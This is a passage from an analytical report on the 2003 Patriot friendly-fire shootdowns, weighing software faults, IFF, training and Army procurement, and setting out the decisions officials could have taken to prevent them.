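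The board concluded that Patriot's largely automatic operation suited heavy missile attacks, but not a campaign with more than 4,000 friendly sorties for each enemy missile. It called for more operator control, which would require new software, displays and training. It also admitted that there was often too little data to establish exactly what had failed.

The task force was only partly independent of the programme. Its government adviser came from the Army office responsible for buying Patriot, and he gave five of the seven briefings at its first meeting, including the one on the friendly-fire investigations. The task force later heard from Air Force investigators, the Army's inspector general and outside analysts, and its criticism was strong. In March 2004 a consultant to the same Army office presented another assessment of the F/A-18's loss, so some work on that case continued eleven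 months after the pilot's death.

### How much the software explains

Sources describe the error behind the second shootdown in two ways. The Defense Science Board and Hawley's 2007 report say that Patriot classified the F/A-18 as a ballistic missile. Hawley's 2017 account says that radar interference created a false missile track, and that the interceptor then found the aircraft. *Machine Failing* similarly says that neighbouring Patriot radars produced "ghost tracks" while following the same aircraft. Engineers needed to correct Patriot's classification rules if it had misclassified a real aircraft, but if the missile track was false, they needed to deal with the interference or change the software to reject such tracks.

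*Machine Failing* traces the deeper cause to how the Army bought the software. In 1985 Raytheon, Patriot's main contractor, won a contract to modernise the system. It followed the waterfall model, so users tested the software too late to change its basic design and had to work around its limitations. Hawley agrees that programmes rarely have the time or money to redesign a system. This is a good explanation of why a fault that testers had seen remained in 2003.

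It explains other parts of the case less well. *Machine Failing* blames Raytheon's technology for the poor IFF, but the Defense Science Board described combat identification as a problem that went beyond Patriot, and the IFF that failed on 23 March was in the British aircraft. The missing communications equipment and missing Mode 1 codes were deployment problems. The purchase of the software also doesn't explain why an order to get ready led to a shot.

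The sources also disagree about training. *Machine Failing* doubts that more experience would have reduced the risk substantially, because the operators had so little time and information. Hawley thinks expertise is essential, although he also considers it unreasonable to expect people to supervise such a system reliably for hours. British investigators found that a short delay would probably have changed the Tornado's label, which supports Hawley on the first shootdown. In the second, a better-trained tactical director might have known what the order would do, but operator training would not have removed the false track.

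Engineers could in principle have read Patriot's classification criteria and narrowed them to the missiles Iraq was known to have, so the technical comparison with a learned component is fairly weak. The standby order is a much closer comparison, because an ordinary command can have an unexpected effect in any automated weapon when commanders restrict part of the weapon and leave the rest running.

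### What the Army funded and what it dropped

In 2004 Major General Michael Vane, who headed the Army's air-defence centre, asked Hawley's laboratory how to keep operators alert through "23 hours and 59 minutes of boredom followed by one minute of panic". In its report that October, Hawley's team recommended giving operators effective control over decisions to fire and reconsidering how much expertise they needed. Vane and his successor supported further work, which continued for five years.

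| Proposed change | Outcome by 2011 |
|---|---|
| Require an operator's consent before each shot | Adopted as a setting called Weapon Safe, which replaced the use of standby |
| Improve control and oversight above the battery | The Army developed and tested new procedures and a new command centre |
| Give units separate training equipment | Units could acquire it |
| Make crews practise difficult, unfamiliar cases with expert instructors | A trial went well, but there was little follow-up |
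| Keep people in crew posts long enough to become expert | The personnel system still moved them too soon |

The Army was therefore more willing to buy equipment and software than to change how it trained and posted people. One reason, according to Hawley, was that a system could be released without anyone paying to fix training problems found in testing. For equipment defects, the programme manager had to produce a "get well" plan before release, and an independent evaluator monitored progress. The evaluator could also report inadequate training to the training commands, but judged that it had no authority to make them act.

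In 2006 the Army tested a major software upgrade meant to correct many of the problems seen in Iraq. The test unit had not reached its training goals, and simulated shootdowns of friendly aircraft, or the conditions that lead to them, were still "all-too-frequent". Hawley's team nevertheless came under "enormous pressure" to support a conditional release, on the promise that the Army would fix the problems later. The formal request for release mostly left out the problems with training and human performance. This was close to accepting the risk without funding a diagnosis or repair.

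Training had improved somewhat by 2017. Trainees were practising incidents like those of 2003 and learning to question the system's labels, and the Army had accepted that Patriot could be wrong. But courses were not much longer, and similar incidents still occurred in tests that departed from the script. Hawley is judging how the Army handled his own recommendations, so he may give too little credit to the alternatives it chose. But his view of training has outside support. He quotes the Pentagon's chief operational tester, who said after a later Patriot trial that the system required more expertise than the Army's training standard provided.

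### Decisions that were still open

Officials had other choices at several points. The public evidence cannot establish that any of them would have saved the three men.

| When | Decision available | Kind | Likely cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before the war | Pay to correct Mode 4 and Patriot's known misclassification | Money | A share of several programmes' budgets |
| Before the war | Tell crews which tracks Patriot had misclassified in tests | Use | A few hours of training |
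| On deployment | Bar a battery with missing communications equipment from firing at supposed anti-radiation missiles on its own authority | Use | More danger to that battery from a real one |
| After the Tornado | Ask engineers to look for every way a battery could fire on a friendly aircraft | Scope | Specialists' time during a war |
| After the Tornado | Test the standby order and tell every headquarters what "ready" would do | Use | Probably hours on a simulator |
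| After the F-16 | Give pilots the batteries' positions and safe return routes | Use | Planning time, and some risk of the enemy learning the positions |
| After the 2006 test | Withhold the new software until trained crews could use it safely | Money and use | A delay to repairs that crews also needed |

Requiring Air Force approval for every shot was also possible after 23 March. This choice is the hardest to judge, because it might have stopped the launch on 2 April but could also have let a real ballistic missile through. Testing the standby order involved no such trade-off, because Patriot could have stayed in use throughout. The test also did not require engineers to know why Patriot had mistaken a Tornado for a missile.
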